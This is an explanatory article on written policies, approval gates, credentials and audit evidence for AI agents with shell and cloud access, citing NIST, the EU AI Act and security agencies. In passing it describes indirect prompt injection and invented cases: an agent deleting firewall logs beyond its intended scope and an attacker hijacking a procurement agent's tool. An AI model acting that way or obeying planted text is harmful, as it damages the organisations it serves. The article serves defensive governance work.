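# Written policies for AI agents with shell and cloud access: what they should say and how reviewers check them

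## Agents that run commands, and the people who review their rules

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to generate more) combined with software that lets it choose actions and carry them out through tools. Some agents have shell capability, meaning they can run operating-system commands, which are typed instructions that do things like install a program or delete a directory. Some also have cloud capability, meaning they can read, create, change or delete the servers, databases and other resources that an organisation rents from a provider such as Amazon or Microsoft.

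Organisations that give agents these powers write a policy for them, an approved document that states what agents may do, who is accountable for them and when a person must approve an action. Auditors, certifiers, customers and regulators read the policy and ask for evidence that the agents follow it. They do not all want the same evidence, partly because they mean different things by "policy" and "test".

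A company might use an agent to maintain its cloud systems, which it runs in two accounts with its provider. The test account holds copies that engineers can break without harm, and the production account runs the service that customers use. The company's policy lets the agent act freely in the test account, but an engineer other than the one who started the task must approve every change in the production account beforehand.

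### From a request to an effect

Suppose an engineer at this company asks the agent to fix the nightly backup, which has stopped working. Several things have to happen before anything in the cloud changes.

1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together what the model will read: the request, any standing instructions, a description of the available tools and the results of earlier steps.
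2. The model replies with text. When it needs to act, the text takes the form of a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and its inputs (the shell tool, say, and one line of command). Nothing outside the software has changed yet.
3. The harness runs the tool call, blocks it or pauses it. If the pause lasts until an authorised person accepts or refuses, it is an approval gate.
4. The command runs under some user's account on the machine. If it concerns the cloud, it also carries a credential, a secret key or short-lived token that tells the provider who is calling. The provider looks up what that identity may do, and accepts or refuses.
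5. The resource changes, the output goes back to the model, and the model picks its next step.

*How Claude Code works*, AI company Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, describes such a loop and notes that the agent can chain dozens of actions. When a user asks Claude Code to fix failing tests, it may run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. Because the user specified none of those steps, approving the task is different from approving an action, and the company's rule concerns the action.

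Whether the harness asks for approval before an action depends on its settings. In Claude Code's Manual mode, it asks before file edits and most shell commands. Anthropic's example prompt shows a short description, the command, and options to accept once, accept and stop asking about similar commands, switch to auto mode, or refuse. In auto mode, a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking anyone, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. Neither mode by itself meets the company's production rule. In Manual mode, the person who answers the prompt is usually the engineer who started the task.

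The word "prior" in the rule also matters, because an engineer who reviews a production change afterwards may be unable to undo it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so a user can restore the earlier version, but Anthropic warns that changes to databases, deployments and other remote systems can't be undone this way.

### Why the credential sets the outer limit

Anthropic's guide describes Claude Code's reach this way: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." If an engineer's laptop holds a production key, the agent can reach production, even if the request mentioned only the test account. If the agent has only a test credential, the cloud provider will refuse its attempt to delete the production database, however the request or command is worded.

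The wording of a request is a much weaker limit, because the model chooses the steps and reads more than the request. An attacker may plant instructions in a log file or web page, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, relates agents to the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which someone without authority induces a program that has it to use it on their behalf. Tallam proposes checking what authority the resulting action needs, regardless of how persuasive the planted text is. If the agent lacks that authority, the attack fails. The case for this is mostly structural, since Tallam measured the core of a policy engine and left a full trial against a live agent benchmark for later. The underlying principle is old, though: least privilege, the practice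 of giving an identity only the permissions its task needs.

An outer limit still leaves the agent many possible actions. Tallam points out that a series of individually permitted actions can add up to something nobody authorised. A credential that can change production can also usually do so with or without an engineer's approval. If the agent holds such a credential all day, the approval rule depends on the harness catching every relevant command. Issuing a short-lived credential only after the second engineer has accepted prevents the agent from acting early, even when the harness misses something.

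The second half of the company's rule, that the approver must not be the engineer who started the task, is harder to tie to a credential because enforcing it requires knowing who started the task. According to Tallam, existing authorisation systems check a single identity, typically the most recent caller, and drop the rest of the chain. When an engineer's request passes through a planning agent to another agent that runs the command, the provider may see only the second agent. Unless the company records the engineer's name elsewhere, reviewers cannot later establish that the engineer and the approver were different people.

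### Four things people call a policy

A security manager, an engineer and a software vendor can each mean something different by "the agent policy". The term can refer to at least four things, and the company needs some version of each.

| What people call "policy" | The company's version | Who or what acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| The written policy | The approved sentence about production changes, with an owner's name | Managers and staff |
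| The procedure | The steps by which an engineer asks a colleague for approval, what the colleague looks at, and where the record goes | The engineers |
| The instruction to the model | A line in a file that the model reads, telling it to ask before it touches production | The model |
| The configuration | A setting that holds production commands until a second engineer accepts | The harness or the cloud provider |

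People most easily mix up the last two, because both may sit in text files in the same project folder. Claude Code reads standing instructions from a file called CLAUDE.md, whose contents Anthropic describes as "context, not enforced configuration". The instructions shape what the model attempts but don't change what the harness allows. The harness applies separate permission rules, whatever the model has decided. When a long session fills the space the model can read at once, Claude Code condenses the earlier conversation, and detailed instructions from the beginning may drop out. Anthropic therefore advises users to put lasting rules in the file. Anthropic's vocabulary can also confuse newcomers, since it recommends its centrally managed settings for "security policies", by which it means configuration.

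Koch (2026) argues in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its working agent has no meaningful check at the moment it acts. Koch means frameworks such as ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These set out aims and responsibilities, which someone must still turn into rules that a machine can apply. Koch, an independent researcher, worked from public summaries of the ISO standards and proposes a method without testing it. The claim is therefore best read as describing how such documents work rather than how many companies fall short.

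The method is useful all the same, because it exposes what a sentence of policy leaves out. Koch rewrites each rule as a control, which in auditing means any measure meant to prevent, detect or correct a stated risk, and gives every control seven parts:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For the company's production rule, the acting party *a* is the agent working on behalf of a particular engineer. The class of action *x* is creating, altering or deleting, and the protected resource *r* is anything in the production account. The precondition φ is that a different engineer has already approved the change. The decision δ is to allow the action if φ holds and otherwise send it to a person. The evidence ε would be a record of both names, the time and the exact command, and *o* is the owner responsible for the whole arrangement. The company's one-sentence rule covers *x*, *r* and φ fairly well but specifies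 no evidence or owner.

Koch would also count this as a good rule for software to apply, since the harness can inspect the action before it happens, the condition is precise and mistakes are hard to undo. Koch gives a similar example, in which a purchasing agent needs human approval above 5,000 euros and a log records who asked, who approved and when. A requirement that the same agent rank suppliers fairly scores low, because no one can reduce fairness to a check that runs before each action.

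### Who reviews the rules, and why

Internal auditors work for the company and tell its directors and senior managers whether the production rule is followed in practice. Ideally, they report any failure before anyone outside the company discovers it.

Outside assessors serve people who cannot inspect a company themselves. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm uses a framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants to report on a service company's controls over matters such as security, availability and confidentiality. The company shares this report with existing and prospective customers, according to arc42's *SOC 2*, an entry in a reference work on software quality. An assessment against ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, ends in a certificate instead. Agent certifiers, a newer group, test the agent itself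 and certify how it behaved, while the older kinds of assessor look mainly at the organisation around it.

Customers' security teams, the main readers of these documents, want to know whether the company's agent could damage or expose their data. The Journal of Accountancy cautions that an accountants' report helps a customer assess risk but does not relieve the customer of responsibility for it. A careful customer would ask, for instance, whether the system the accountants examined included the agent and its production credential. Regulators enforce legal duties, and they may want the policy in advance or the records after an accident.

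### Design, operation and three ways of looking

SOC reports come in two types. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Appraising Operating Effectiveness of Controls for Your SOC 1 or 2 Audit*, the accountant's Type 1 report covers whether the company has described its system fairly and whether its controls are suitably designed for their objectives. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked.

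The difference between design and operation comes from auditing, and *AS 2201* explains it. The standard comes from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It concerns controls over financial reporting, so it does not govern cloud agents as such, but its terms apply well to them.

An auditor testing a control's design asks whether the control would meet its objective if competent people with the right authority operated it as prescribed. At the company, an auditor might do a walkthrough, following one production change from request to effect, and look for ways around the gate. For example, the engineer who started the task might be able to approve it from a second login, or a key on someone's laptop might give access to production without going through the gate. Either would be a design flaw even if nobody had ever used it.

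In a test of operation, the auditor checks whether the control worked as designed, usually by sampling events over a period, and whether the person who performed it had the authority and competence to do so. A well-designed gate can fail this test if, for example, someone switched it off for two weeks or the second engineer knew nothing about databases. The PCAOB ranks the evidence from weakest to strongest as inquiry, observation, inspection of documents and re-performance, in which the auditor carries out the control again independently. Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control is effective. The PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations, meaning unauthorised departures from it.

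The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for public-company auditors, advises that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence that a review was effective. The auditor also needs to see what the reviewer looked into and concluded. By that standard, a log that only names the second engineer who approved each change would show that someone accepted it, but not whether they read it.

NIST's glossary entry *assessment method*, which draws on the institute's guide SP 800-53A, lists three methods an assessor can use: examine, interview and test. Ross and Pillitteri (2024) define each one in *Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information*, whose procedures they derived from the same guide. Examining means reviewing, studying or inspecting something, and interviewing means discussing it with people. Testing means exercising an activity or a mechanism under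 specified conditions and comparing what happens with what should happen. In their worked example, on restricting privileged accounts, the assessor may examine the access policy and the list of such accounts, interview administrators, and test the mechanisms that limit privilege.

At the company, an assessor could examine the policy, the harness settings and the approval log, then interview a few engineers about what they check before accepting. For the test, the assessor would have the agent attempt a harmless production change without approval and see whether anything stops it.

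Auditors and NIST use the word "test" differently. An auditor's test of operation may consist largely of reading records, which NIST would call examining, so a company that says its production rule "has passed testing" could mean either. Missing records can count against a company under NIST's approach as well, because Ross and Pillitteri allow only two findings, "satisfied" and "other than satisfied". An assessor who cannot get enough information to decide may record the second, so a gate that never failed but left no log could receive that finding.

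An agent fits awkwardly into NIST's scheme, in which Ross and Pillitteri list documents, technical safeguards, activities and people as the things an assessor looks at. It is software but hardly a safeguard, and it follows written instructions somewhat as staff do.

Reviewers who share all of these terms can still disagree about when the company's production rule should count as a control. Some accept the rule once the company has written it down, approved it and made a named person accountable for it. Others want months of records showing that a second engineer approved each production change before it was made. Many security engineers would trust the rule only if software blocked each change until the approval arrived. Agent certifiers want to test the agent itself, to see what it does when the rule blocks it from finishing its task.

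## The case for written rules, and what they should say

A written rule settles several things that logs and software settings leave open. This is a reason to count it as a control if it has an owner, even though a document cannot stop a command from running.

A written policy should say who answers for an accident. Suppose a company's agent, while repairing the nightly backup, deletes a production disk that held the only copy of some customer files. The engineer who typed the request can blame the team that configured the harness, and that team can blame the manager who bought the agent. The law firm Lander & Rogers recommends that each agent have a business owner who is responsible for its purpose, approval settings and operation, even if someone else built or maintains the technology. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with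 five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, also advises organisations to define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies.

A written rule also settles, before anyone is under pressure, what the agent may do. An engineer facing a broken backup at night has good reason to let the agent carry on. Without a rule, the decision falls to that engineer or to the model, which may not pause for approval. The six agencies want the system's designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval.

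Reviewers also need a written policy to measure against. Software company GitLab's *How to govern agentic AI, MCPs, and AI code assistants* (2026) recommends one policy for the whole organisation over separate team habits, partly because a single policy helps auditors verify how staff use AI.

Software is also bad at some of the judgements involved. A harness can check that a second engineer clicked "accept", but it can't easily determine whether that engineer knows enough about databases, whether an outage justifies breaking the usual rule, or how much risk the company should take on to save its engineers time. A policy can assign each of those decisions to a particular person.

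### The objection that a document stops nothing

An executive at the finance-software vendor Basware writes in TechRadar's *Keeping control as AI agents gain autonomy* that "a boundary that only lives in a policy document means nothing." The executive argues that an agent's permissions set its real limits, and that the rule has to appear in those permissions.

This is right about prevention, because the agent's credential, rather than the document, limits what it can do. The six agencies describe an invented case in which an agent that installs updates has broad write access to a file system. Someone asks it to apply a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow both, and a written policy against deleting logs would not have stopped it.

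If a company sets permissions for an agent but has no written policy, an auditor can report only whether the agent stayed within its permissions, not whether it deviated from what the company intended. For example, the agent might open a port in the production firewall, as its permissions allow. The engineer who set those permissions may have meant to allow this, or may have copied them from another project. The log shows what the agent did and the settings show what it could do, but neither records what the company had decided.

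Another invented case from the agencies supports this reply. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because every action runs under a trusted identity. A reviewer who had only the permissions would find nothing wrong with them, but a written scope would let the reviewer ask why an agent for vendor emails was editing contracts.

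The Basware executive's own advice, to turn policy into permissions, requires a policy to start from. So a written policy is necessary for judging an agent's conduct even where it does nothing to restrain the agent. How much it improves safety is harder to say, because the agencies base their advice on threat analysis and illustrative scenarios and give no measurements of organisations before and after they wrote such a policy.

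### From a vague sentence to one that can fail

The reply works only if the policy is precise enough for an auditor to tell when it has been broken. Suppose the company's policy had read "significant changes must be supervised", and an auditor found that the agent had enlarged a production database while an engineer had the session open in another window. The company could say that the change was too small to be significant, or that the engineer was supervising, and the auditor could not disprove either claim.

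Real policies usually do better than this and still leave gaps. The UK Home Office's *SEGAS-00020 Use AI*, a standard for engineers that the department updated in March 2026, requires a human to review and approve AI-assisted outputs before they reach production. It also requires teams to mark AI-assisted changes and make them traceable. But it describes the reviewers as "suitably qualified and experienced people" and does not specify who qualifies, whether the person who asked for the change may approve it, or how long an approval lasts. A companion page, Home Office's *SEGAS-00020*, turns each requirement into a question about a codebase that can be answered yes, no or not applicable, so two teams with very different habits could both honestly answer yes.

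In fairness, the Home Office wrote for coding assistants, whose work normally passes through code review. A command that an agent runs directly against a cloud account may never go near one. For that case the company could write:

> The agent may create, alter or delete a resource in the production account only after an engineer on the approvers list has approved the exact command. The engineer who started the task may not approve its commands. Each approval covers one run of the command and expires after 30 minutes. A request that nobody answers within an hour counts as refused. The change log records both engineers' names, the command, the times of approval and execution, and the result. The head of platform engineering owns this rule, which expires on 31 March 2027 unless she renews it.

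The company can choose the time limits, but the policy should include them. To test the clause, a reviewer takes the cloud provider's own record of every change the agent made in production and looks for an acceptance matching each one. A change is a deviation if it has no acceptance, ran 40 minutes after its acceptance, or carries the same name twice. The clause also resolves the earlier database example, because an open window is not an acceptance.

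The rule no longer includes the word "significant", because someone, possibly the agent, would have to judge significance each time. The drawback is that an engineer must now approve trivial changes, such as renaming a server's label. If that becomes a nuisance, the company can exempt harmless changes by naming them.

### What the agents are and what they may touch

A policy needs an inventory, because no one can apply rules to an agent they don't know exists. For each agent, the company would record its owner, purpose, model, harness and the accounts it can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise periodically comparing the inventory with the agents that are running, and denying access to any agent or key missing from it. The comparison matters at least as much as the inventory, since an engineer can start an agent on a laptop in a few minutes without telling anyone.

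The register should name the owner before the agent connects to real systems. According to advice New Business published, the people responsible should also have the power and the incentive to intervene. An owner whose bonus depends on how many tasks the agent completes has little incentive to use that power.

The rules should next specify the permitted tools, accounts and environments. The UK Ministry of Justice's *AI Governance Framework*, which covers coding agents among other tools, lists the AI services that staff may use on the ministry's devices, but an approved agent can still have far too much access. In a proposal for GitLab's agent platform, its developers explain that once someone had approved an agent for a project, the agent could use any of its tools there, including destructive ones. The company's register should therefore state that the backup agent may use the shell and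 the cloud provider's command-line program, freely in the test account and through the approval gate in production.

The policy should also state what the agent must not do. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises organisations to document which activities are inside and outside an agent's scope, and any "red lines" it must not cross, according to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. The NCSC published this interim advice on 20 August, and Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The company's red lines might include turning off logging and copying customer data out of production.

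The six agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Changing a production account is hard to describe that way. If the company lets an agent do it anyway, the policy should name the person who accepted the risk.

### Sorting commands by what they can do

Requiring approval for every action would make the agent useless, so a policy has to sort actions into classes. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* sorts tools into those that read, those that write and those that delete. An administrator then sets each tool to run without approval, to run only after the user approves, or to stay blocked and hidden from the agent.

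This works well when each tool does one thing, but a shell can do many things. The command `find`, for example, lists files, but with one extra option it deletes them. For shell commands, the policy has to classify the effect by whether anyone can undo it and how far the damage could spread. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that uses both criteria. It applies rules that forbid actions first, then rules that allow low-risk actions, and sends everything else to a person, so a command nobody foresaw waits for approval. The paper also describes a trade-off between coarse classes, which block safe actions, and very fine ones, which are hard to maintain.

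Some systems calculate a risk score for each action instead. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) supports using these scores to decide whether a permitted action needs an extra approval or more logging, but argues that they must not replace fixed prohibitions. For example, if a policy forbids sending personal data outside the organisation without approval, a low risk score should not let an agent skip that approval.

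The company's approval table could look like this.

| Action | Example | Who must accept | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Looking at backup logs or server status | Nobody | The agent cannot read customer records or stored passwords |
| Changes in the test account | Restarting a copy of the backup job | Nobody | The agent holds only a test credential |
| Changes in production | Moving the backup to a different hour | A listed engineer who did not start the task | One exact command, within 30 minutes |
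| Deletion in production | Removing old backups | That engineer and the owner of the data | Someone has confirmed that a restorable copy exists |
| Permission changes | Giving the backup job access to more storage | Nobody can accept; the agent may only propose | A security engineer makes the change by hand |

The rule for reading includes a condition because a read-only command can still expose a lot of information. Permission changes have the strictest rule because one change can loosen the limits in every other row. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges at all.

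The policy should also say which approvals a user may switch off. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a working system in which coding agents help scientists run computing jobs. Users can turn off confirmation for routine shell commands, but the deployed settings still require it for submitting a workflow. The designers arrived at this arrangement while running the system. The company's equivalent would be to let engineers turn off confirmation only in the test account.

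### Approving a change

An approver should understand the change and bear some of its consequences. Software vendor PromptQL's *How to Make an AI Wait for Human Approval Before Acting* (2026) recommends sending each request to the owner of the outcome and letting only designated reviewers accept it. A company could list its approvers by subject, so that a database change reaches someone who works on databases.

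The rule against self-approval exists because the engineer who started the task wants it finished and has already decided it is a good idea. If a team has only one engineer on duty at night, the policy has to name someone outside the team who can approve the change, or require it to wait until morning. The six agencies would let several agents jointly approve moderate-stakes actions, with a human added for high stakes. But agents built on the same model may share the same mistake, so the company has good reason not to accept an agent's approval in place of a second engineer's.

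The rule should also specify what the approver sees. PromptQL lists the target, its current state, the exact change and the reason. For example, if an agent proposes to keep backups for 7 days because the disk is full, the command alone looks like housekeeping. The approver needs to see the current setting of 30 days to recognize that the change would discard 23 days of backups. The current state should come from the cloud provider, not the agent's summary, which may be wrong or repeat text that an attacker planted. Approvers may still not read this information, which is a separate problem.

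*ANASSA* (2026), a proposed design for agents that work with geographic data, specifies that the record of each decision should include the approver's identity and role, the time, the decision, any modification, the evidence the approver viewed and the exact revision of the plan. Recording the revision prevents the agent from quietly substituting another plan, because the approval doesn't cover changes made after it was given.

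Approvals also become outdated. A command that was safe at noon may have a different effect at three if a colleague has since changed the same database. That is why there is a 30-minute limit and a ban on standing approvals in production. An engineer who picks Claude Code's option to stop asking about similar commands approves commands that nobody has seen yet.

The policy should also cover approval requests that nobody answers. In PromptQL's scheme, an unanswered request expires as a rejection. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does the opposite in its middle tier, where the user is notified and has a brief window, perhaps 30 seconds, to cancel before the action goes through. That is reasonable for an email draft, but in production it would approve every action proposed while the engineers were asleep. The Ministry of Justice (2025) takes the cautious position that AI systems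 should default to human control when they meet conditions outside their scope. But rejecting an unanswered request leaves the backup broken overnight, so the policy should say whom the harness alerts when a request expires.

### Credentials, sub-agents and outside tools

A reviewer can tell the agent's changes from the engineers' only if the agent has its own identity. Turner reports that the NCSC advises giving each agent an identity distinct from any human user's and making its credentials expire as soon as is workable. The NCSC also suggests using software that adds the credential to a request in transit, so that the agent never holds it.

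The written rule should state a credential's maximum lifetime and who may issue it. If the company issues its production credential only after approval, the rule could limit the credential to one resource and make it expire when the approval ends. A reviewer can compare those limits with the provider's records, which isn't possible with a rule like "Credentials should be short-lived."

Agents can also start other agents to handle parts of a task, and a policy that covers only the first agent leaves a large gap. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose that an agent never pass on more authority than it has, and that each handover include an expiry, a way to revoke it and a record of where it came from. Their proposal is for an architecture, and they do not claim superior performance. The six agencies ask for similar controls, including expiry timers and recorded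 chains of grants. For the company, this means an agent with test access cannot create a helper with production access, and an engineer's approval of one agent's command does not extend to that agent's helpers.

The policy should also cover outside tools, because their output is another route for indirect prompt injection. The agencies note that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. They recommend an approved list that fixes each tool's name and version. The policy should specify who may add to that list and who checks what each new tool can access.

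### Records, exceptions and stopping

The logging clause has to cover what the company records, where it keeps the records and who can alter them. The NCSC advises recording the agent's transcripts, access logs and network traffic, where possible in a form that nobody can change. The agencies recommend running agents where they have no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

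The company can decide how long to keep logs based on the period its reviewers will examine. If an accountant will review a full year of production changes but the company erases its logs after 30 days, the accountant will have no logs to sample for the other eleven months. Some laws also set minimum retention periods.

No rule fits every situation, so the policy needs a way to allow exceptions openly. During a serious outage, the company might let one engineer start and approve production changes alone for four hours. That is an exception if someone other than that engineer grants it and records the clause, the account, the reason and the end time. Without those details it is a deviation. GitLab recommends also recording the version of the policy that applied, so that a later auditor doesn't judge an old decision by a new rule. The end time matters most, because an exception without one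 effectively changes the policy without approval. Renewing an exception every month suggests that the rule is wrong.

If a company has no process for approving exceptions, engineers will probably break the rules during outages anyway and keep quiet about it. Reviewers then won't be able to tell an emergency from carelessness.

People are more likely to think they already have an emergency stop clause than any other. *Scaling agentic AI*, by the audit and advisory firm Forvis Mazars, says an organisation must be clear about, among other things, how to pause, correct or shut down an agent. The NCSC warns that ending the agent's process may not be enough, and that staff may also need to cut its network access and its connection to the model. At the company, someone should also revoke the agent's credentials and check for commands that the cloud provider is still carrying out. The policy should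 let any engineer on duty stop the agent without asking, but let only the owner restart it.

Finally, the policy should list the events that trigger a review. An annual review is too slow when a vendor can replace the model between reviews and change how the agent behaves under the same rules. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a structured record of what an agent may do, which reviewers can compare between releases to find changes in tools, prompts, approval rules and logging. The company could also list wider credentials, new accounts and any incident as triggers. After each event, the owner of the affected clauses should reapprove or change them.

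### Oversight that rises with risk

The approval table is a simple form of graduated oversight, in which actions that could do more harm get more human attention. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) proposes a fuller version that rates whole agents. Its hypothetical tool-using agent has a middling average score but lands in the high-risk tier because it can reach into other systems and data could leak out in many ways. Such a rating helps a company decide which agents need the most scrutiny, but not which commands an approver should refuse.

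Kang (2026), in *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering*, sorts individual tasks instead. The proposal covers agents that write and deploy code in regulated industries such as banking, so applying it to cloud commands is a stretch, though a modest one. It rates each task on whether the code affects a function that regulators single out for human oversight, how close it is to customers, whether the bank can reverse it, and what data it involves. The ratings lead to one of three tiers:

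- In Tier 1, a person approves the approach before the agent writes any code, and approves again before deployment. Kang's fictional bank puts a change to its loan threshold here.
- In Tier 2, the agent writes and tests alone, and a person approves deployment. Adding a date filter to the mobile app is the example.
- In Tier 3, the code goes live without a person's approval, and monitoring follows. The bank uses this for its internal engineering tools.

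Kang adds a list of required evidence for each tier and rules for moving work between tiers, both of which the company's table lacks. The higher tiers require the reviewer's identity and a signed authorisation as well as the test results. Loosening oversight requires at least 20 clean deployments in a row, no anomalies, a rejection rate below 5% and the agreement of compliance staff. Oversight tightens immediately after events such as a security incident. Making oversight harder to loosen than to tighten is sensible, although a low rejection rate may also mean that reviewers accept whatever they see.

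Nobody has tested the scheme in use. Kang had no production data, and a planned review by 5 to 8 practitioners had not yet happened. The main estimate, that graduated oversight keeps 84 to 97% of the speed of ungoverned agents, is calculated from assumed figures. The central case, 91%, assumes that 70% of the work falls in Tier 3 and runs there at 98% of full speed.

The printed algorithm also contradicts Kang's claims that raising any risk never reduces oversight and that uncertain cases move up to Tier 1. It assigns tasks that directly affect customers to Tier 2 before it checks how certain the ratings are. An uncertain task therefore gets less oversight if it directly affects customers (Tier 2) than if it is internal (Tier 1). Checking certainty before this step would fix the problem.

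A second gap, which matters more for the company, is that the algorithm considers reversibility only when a task indirectly supports customers. A purely internal task with no link to a function that regulators single out can reach Tier 3 even if nobody could undo it. For example, a script that permanently deletes internal backups might run without approval. The deletion row in the company's table would prevent this.

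Kang does suggest an easy way to find such faults, which is to run the classification in the background and compare its results with people's judgement before relying on it. The company could apply its own table to last quarter's production changes and see which ones its engineers would have wanted to stop.

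## What laws, regulators and security agencies require in writing

Very few laws require a company to write a policy for its AI agents. Most government publications on the subject are advisory, and which binding rules apply depends mainly on what an organisation does, such as lending money, running a US federal computer system or sorting job applicants. A company that uses an agent to maintain its cloud systems may not yet be legally required to have a rule about production changes.

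### When the EU AI Act applies to an agent

The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, is binding law. It covers companies that put AI systems on the EU market, which it calls providers, and organisations that use AI systems in their work, which it calls deployers. For Claude Code, Anthropic would be the provider and the company using it would be the deployer. The Act can also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their system's output.

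Most of the Act's duties on oversight and records apply only to high-risk systems, and shell access alone doesn't make an agent high-risk. Article 6 classifies systems by their purpose. It covers AI that is a product, or a safety part of a product, for which EU law already requires an outside check, such as some medical devices. It also covers the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and parts of policing.

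An agent that repairs backups fits neither description. The nearest entry in Annex III covers safety components used in managing critical digital infrastructure. Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes these as components that directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity or people's health and property. Its examples include systems that control fire alarms in cloud computing centres, and it excludes components meant only for cybersecurity. An agent that restarts servers is therefore probably outside the category. An agent that manages a data centre's cooling is harder to classify, because overheating can start a fire.

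The same agent can become high-risk if someone gives it different work. Suppose a manager asks the backup agent to read a folder of job applications and rank the candidates. Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, such as those doing a narrow procedural task, but never a system that profiles people. Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose agent to a high-risk use also takes on the provider's much heavier duties.

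The company's approval table would not cover this, because it sorts commands by their effect on cloud resources, and opening the applications would count as reading. So the policy should list forbidden purposes as well as forbidden commands.

### What the Act asks for once an agent is high-risk

Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. The article doesn't require anyone to approve each action beforehand. It does normally require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits.

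The company's rule is therefore stricter than Article 14 about timing, because a second engineer must accept each command, but looser about understanding, because that engineer doesn't have to know how the agent tends to fail. A provider may also identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, so a second approver could become a legal duty if those instructions call for one.

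Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Employers must tell affected workers before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

Article 12 requires the system to be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to help people identify risks and monitor how it works. For most systems it doesn't list the fields, so a log could satisfy it without naming the person who approved a command. Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, but a yearly audit needs logs that go back further.

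Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market. Annex IV lists its contents, including the system's purpose and design, the oversight measures, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep the documentation for ten years. Article 17 comes closest to requiring a policy by name, since providers must document their quality management system in written policies, procedures and instructions. Article 26 contains no equivalent for deployers.

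The Act also contains little about credentials. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to exploit their weaknesses, but the articles on oversight and logging don't require deployers to give an agent a separate identity or a short-lived key.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original date was 2 August 2026, and many guides still give it. The EU postponed it with amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to a National Law Review article of that month. Once the duties apply, a deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower).

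### A catalogue that does ask for a policy

NIST's SP 800-53, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, calls for written policy much more directly. The fifth revision of this catalogue of controls dates from 2020. US federal agencies must apply it to all their systems except national security systems, which follow separate rules. Contractors that run systems for an agency take on the same controls through their contracts. Companies that sell cloud services to agencies usually meet them through FedRAMP, the government's authorisation programme for such services. Adoption is voluntary for everyone else.

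The first access control in the catalogue, AC-1, requires a written access policy covering purpose, scope, roles, responsibilities, management commitment, coordination between departments and compliance. The organisation must also write procedures for carrying out the policy, designate an official to manage both, and review them at set intervals and after certain events. Each family of controls opens with a similar requirement, so an agency also needs policies on logging and on changes to its systems.

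The catalogue leaves blanks for the organisation to fill in, including how often it reviews the policy and which events trigger an extra review. An agency could therefore comply with AC-1 without reviewing its rules when a vendor replaces the model behind an agent. The company's policy would require that review by listing a new model as a trigger.

Several other controls bear on the company's production rule, even though NIST wrote them before agents of this kind were in use.

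| Control | What it asks for | How it would apply to the company's agent |
|---|---|---|
| AC-3(2), dual authorisation | Two authorised people approve the privileged commands or other actions that the organisation chooses | A second engineer accepts each production command |
| AC-5, separation of duties | The organisation documents which duties different people must hold and sets access to match | The engineer who starts a task cannot approve its commands |
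| AC-6, least privilege | Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access their tasks need | The agent counts as a process acting for an engineer |
| CM-3, change control | Someone reviews each proposed change to a controlled system, and the organisation records the decision | The approval log covers production changes |
| AU-3, content of audit records | Records show what happened, when, where, from what source, with what outcome and who was involved | The log names the agent as well as both engineers |

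Federal agencies don't have to apply every NIST control. NIST sets baselines of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact, and none of the three includes dual authorisation. An agency could therefore meet even the high baseline without having a second person approve individual commands. The moderate and high baselines include CM-3, the control on configuration changes, but the organisation decides which types of change it covers. An agency that excludes routine commands could let an AI agent run them without any approval.

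### NIST's unfinished work on agents

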